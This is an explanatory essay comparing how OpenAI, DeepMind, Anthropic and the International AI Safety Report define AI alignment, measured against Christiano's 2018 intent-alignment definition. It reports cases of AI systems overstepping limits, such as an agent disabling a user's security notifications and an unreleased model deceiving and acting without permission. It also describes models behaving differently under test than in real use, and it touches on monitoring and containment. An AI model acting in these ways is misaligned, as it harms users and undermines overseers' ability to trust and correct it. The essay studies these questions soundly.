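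Since 2024, OpenAI has published a document, the Model Spec, describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives its three main goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to maintain OpenAI's license to operate. The "developers" here are businesses that build products with OpenAI's models, whereas DeepMind uses the word for the laboratory itself. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, so there is no single *H*. A model can comply with the document whatever its motives. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* accordingly reported early results on how well the company's models adhered to the Model Spec's principles.

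The Model Spec's 2025 edition distinguishes misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, much as DeepMind distinguishes misalignment, mistakes and misuse. But OpenAI counts misunderstandings as misaligned goals, such as when a user asks an assistant to clean up his computer desktop and it deletes all his files. Christiano would call this a mistake, as long as the assistant was trying to help.

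OpenAI still defines safety partly in terms of an AI's motives. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* records a livestream of October 2025 in which the company listed five layers of safety, from the most internal to the most external: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. OpenAI considered the first layer, what an AI fundamentally cares about, the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. Christiano's definition seems to fall between the first two layers, because it concerns what an AI cares about but requires the AI to care about a person's wishes.

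OpenAI's 2026 definitions are mainly about behavior. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tries to determine how far people can trust a model to "behave as intended" in every situation it might encounter. It tests whether models get around restrictions, mislead users, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. It also counts violations of the Model Spec's principles as alignment failures, so alignment includes whatever values OpenAI has written into that document.

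One of OpenAI's cases shows how much wider this is than the 2018 definition. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. OpenAI discusses the case as a form of misalignment, although the agent may have been trying to do what the user wanted.

The Wall Street Journal used a similar definition but differed on which behaviours count as alignment failures. Its article, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, explained alignment as how well a model adheres to what humans would like it to do. It reported deception as an alignment problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI decided not to release, but described going ahead without permission as "another issue". Exceeding permissions is also an alignment failure according to the list in *How we measure alignment*.

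Behavior is easier to measure than motive, but motives still matter under a behavioral definition of alignment. OpenAI cannot test a model in every possible situation, so it has to predict the model's behavior from a limited number of tests. In one study, OpenAI was somewhat surprised to find that models with a strong tendency toward "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggested that what a model thinks a test is about helps to explain the difference, so researchers had to know something about how the model understood its situation to predict its behavior.

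OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is about the evidence a developer should have to produce before continuing to train a leading model by reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* divides the proposals into alignment training, containment and monitoring, and explains alignment as training a model to take reliable actions in intended ways.

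This explanation is broader than Christiano's because it includes reliability, which Shah's split assigns to competence. But it keeps containment separate from alignment, just as Christiano left out boxing in 2018. DeepMind also separates the two in its plan for misalignment, where the first line of defense is to train an aligned model and the second is to limit the damage if that fails. OpenAI's 2026 texts, though, only resemble Christiano's definition.

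### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models departs furthest from the 2018 definition. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful, but also to have good values of its own and act on them. Mondaq's *What Kind Of Person Is Your AI?* describes the 84-page document as a hierarchy of values with reasons attached, which should help the model handle new conflicts.

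Anthropic calls a business that builds a product on Claude an "operator" and a person who talks to Claude a "user". Claude should normally give both what they want, sensibly interpreted, but it can refuse to do something seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. That refusal addresses the case of a developer who means harm, but only as long as the people who control Claude's training leave it in place.

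Anthropic considered the alternative of an AI that cares only about obeying. Anthropic worried that such an AI would have no other values to restrain it if it stopped obeying, and that training a model to be obedient and indifferent might change its character in unwanted ways. These concerns are reasonable, but like Christiano's claims about corrigibility, they are predictions about training.

For now, however, Anthropic gives Claude's values a lower priority than what it calls broad safety, which mainly means that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It does this because training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape in order to avoid correction.

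The constitution keeps the part of Christiano's 2017 idea of corrigibility in which an AI accepts correction. Christiano expected the AI to do so because it cared about what its overseer wanted, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to do so even when it disagrees. The constitution also avoids the simple choice between obedience and good values that Herd had described, because Claude can refuse to cut off the tenant's heating and still let people switch Claude off.

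Anthropic relies on a model that has already learned from human writing what words like "helpful" and "harmless" mean, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains. This removes much of the need for a formal definition of human values, which Christiano had doubted anyone could give. But a model can understand what "harmless" means without caring about being harmless, so people still need to know what it is trying to do.

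The constitution has a documented connection to the earlier discussion through Joseph Carlsmith, who helped to write it and whose 2021 report used Christiano's map. However, the constitution replaces intent alignment as the overall goal and keeps only some of its parts.

### An international definition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values. Depending on the context, these can be the intentions or values of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. This definition is broad enough to include most of the others.

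Like the 2018 framing, the word "propensity" separates what an AI tends to do from what it can do, but the rest of the definition is much broader than that framing. The landlord's AI could be both aligned with him and misaligned with society, so calling an AI aligned or misaligned means little without saying whose intentions or values are at issue. The definition resembles Christiano's too loosely to show that one came from the other.

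| Document | Date | Whose intent | Motive or behavior | Are values included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's definition, for comparison | April 2018 | The operator's | Motive | No |
| OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* | August 2022 | Humans', not further specified | Mainly behavior | Yes |
| OpenAI's Superalignment announcement | July 2023 | Humans', not further specified | Behavior | No |
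| OpenAI's Model Spec | First published in 2024 | OpenAI's, then developers', then users' | Behavior | Yes, as written principles |
| DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues | April 2025 | The developer's | Harmful behavior, judged by its causes in the model or its training | Only those the developer intends |
| Anthropic's constitution | January 2026 | Anthropic's, operators' and users', within limits | Both | Yes, as Claude's own |
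| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Depends on the context | Propensity to behave in a certain way | Yes |
| OpenAI's text on safety cases, as The Indian Express explains it | September 2026 | The developer's, by implication | Behavior | No |
| OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* | 2026 | OpenAI's | Behavior | Yes, through the Model Spec |
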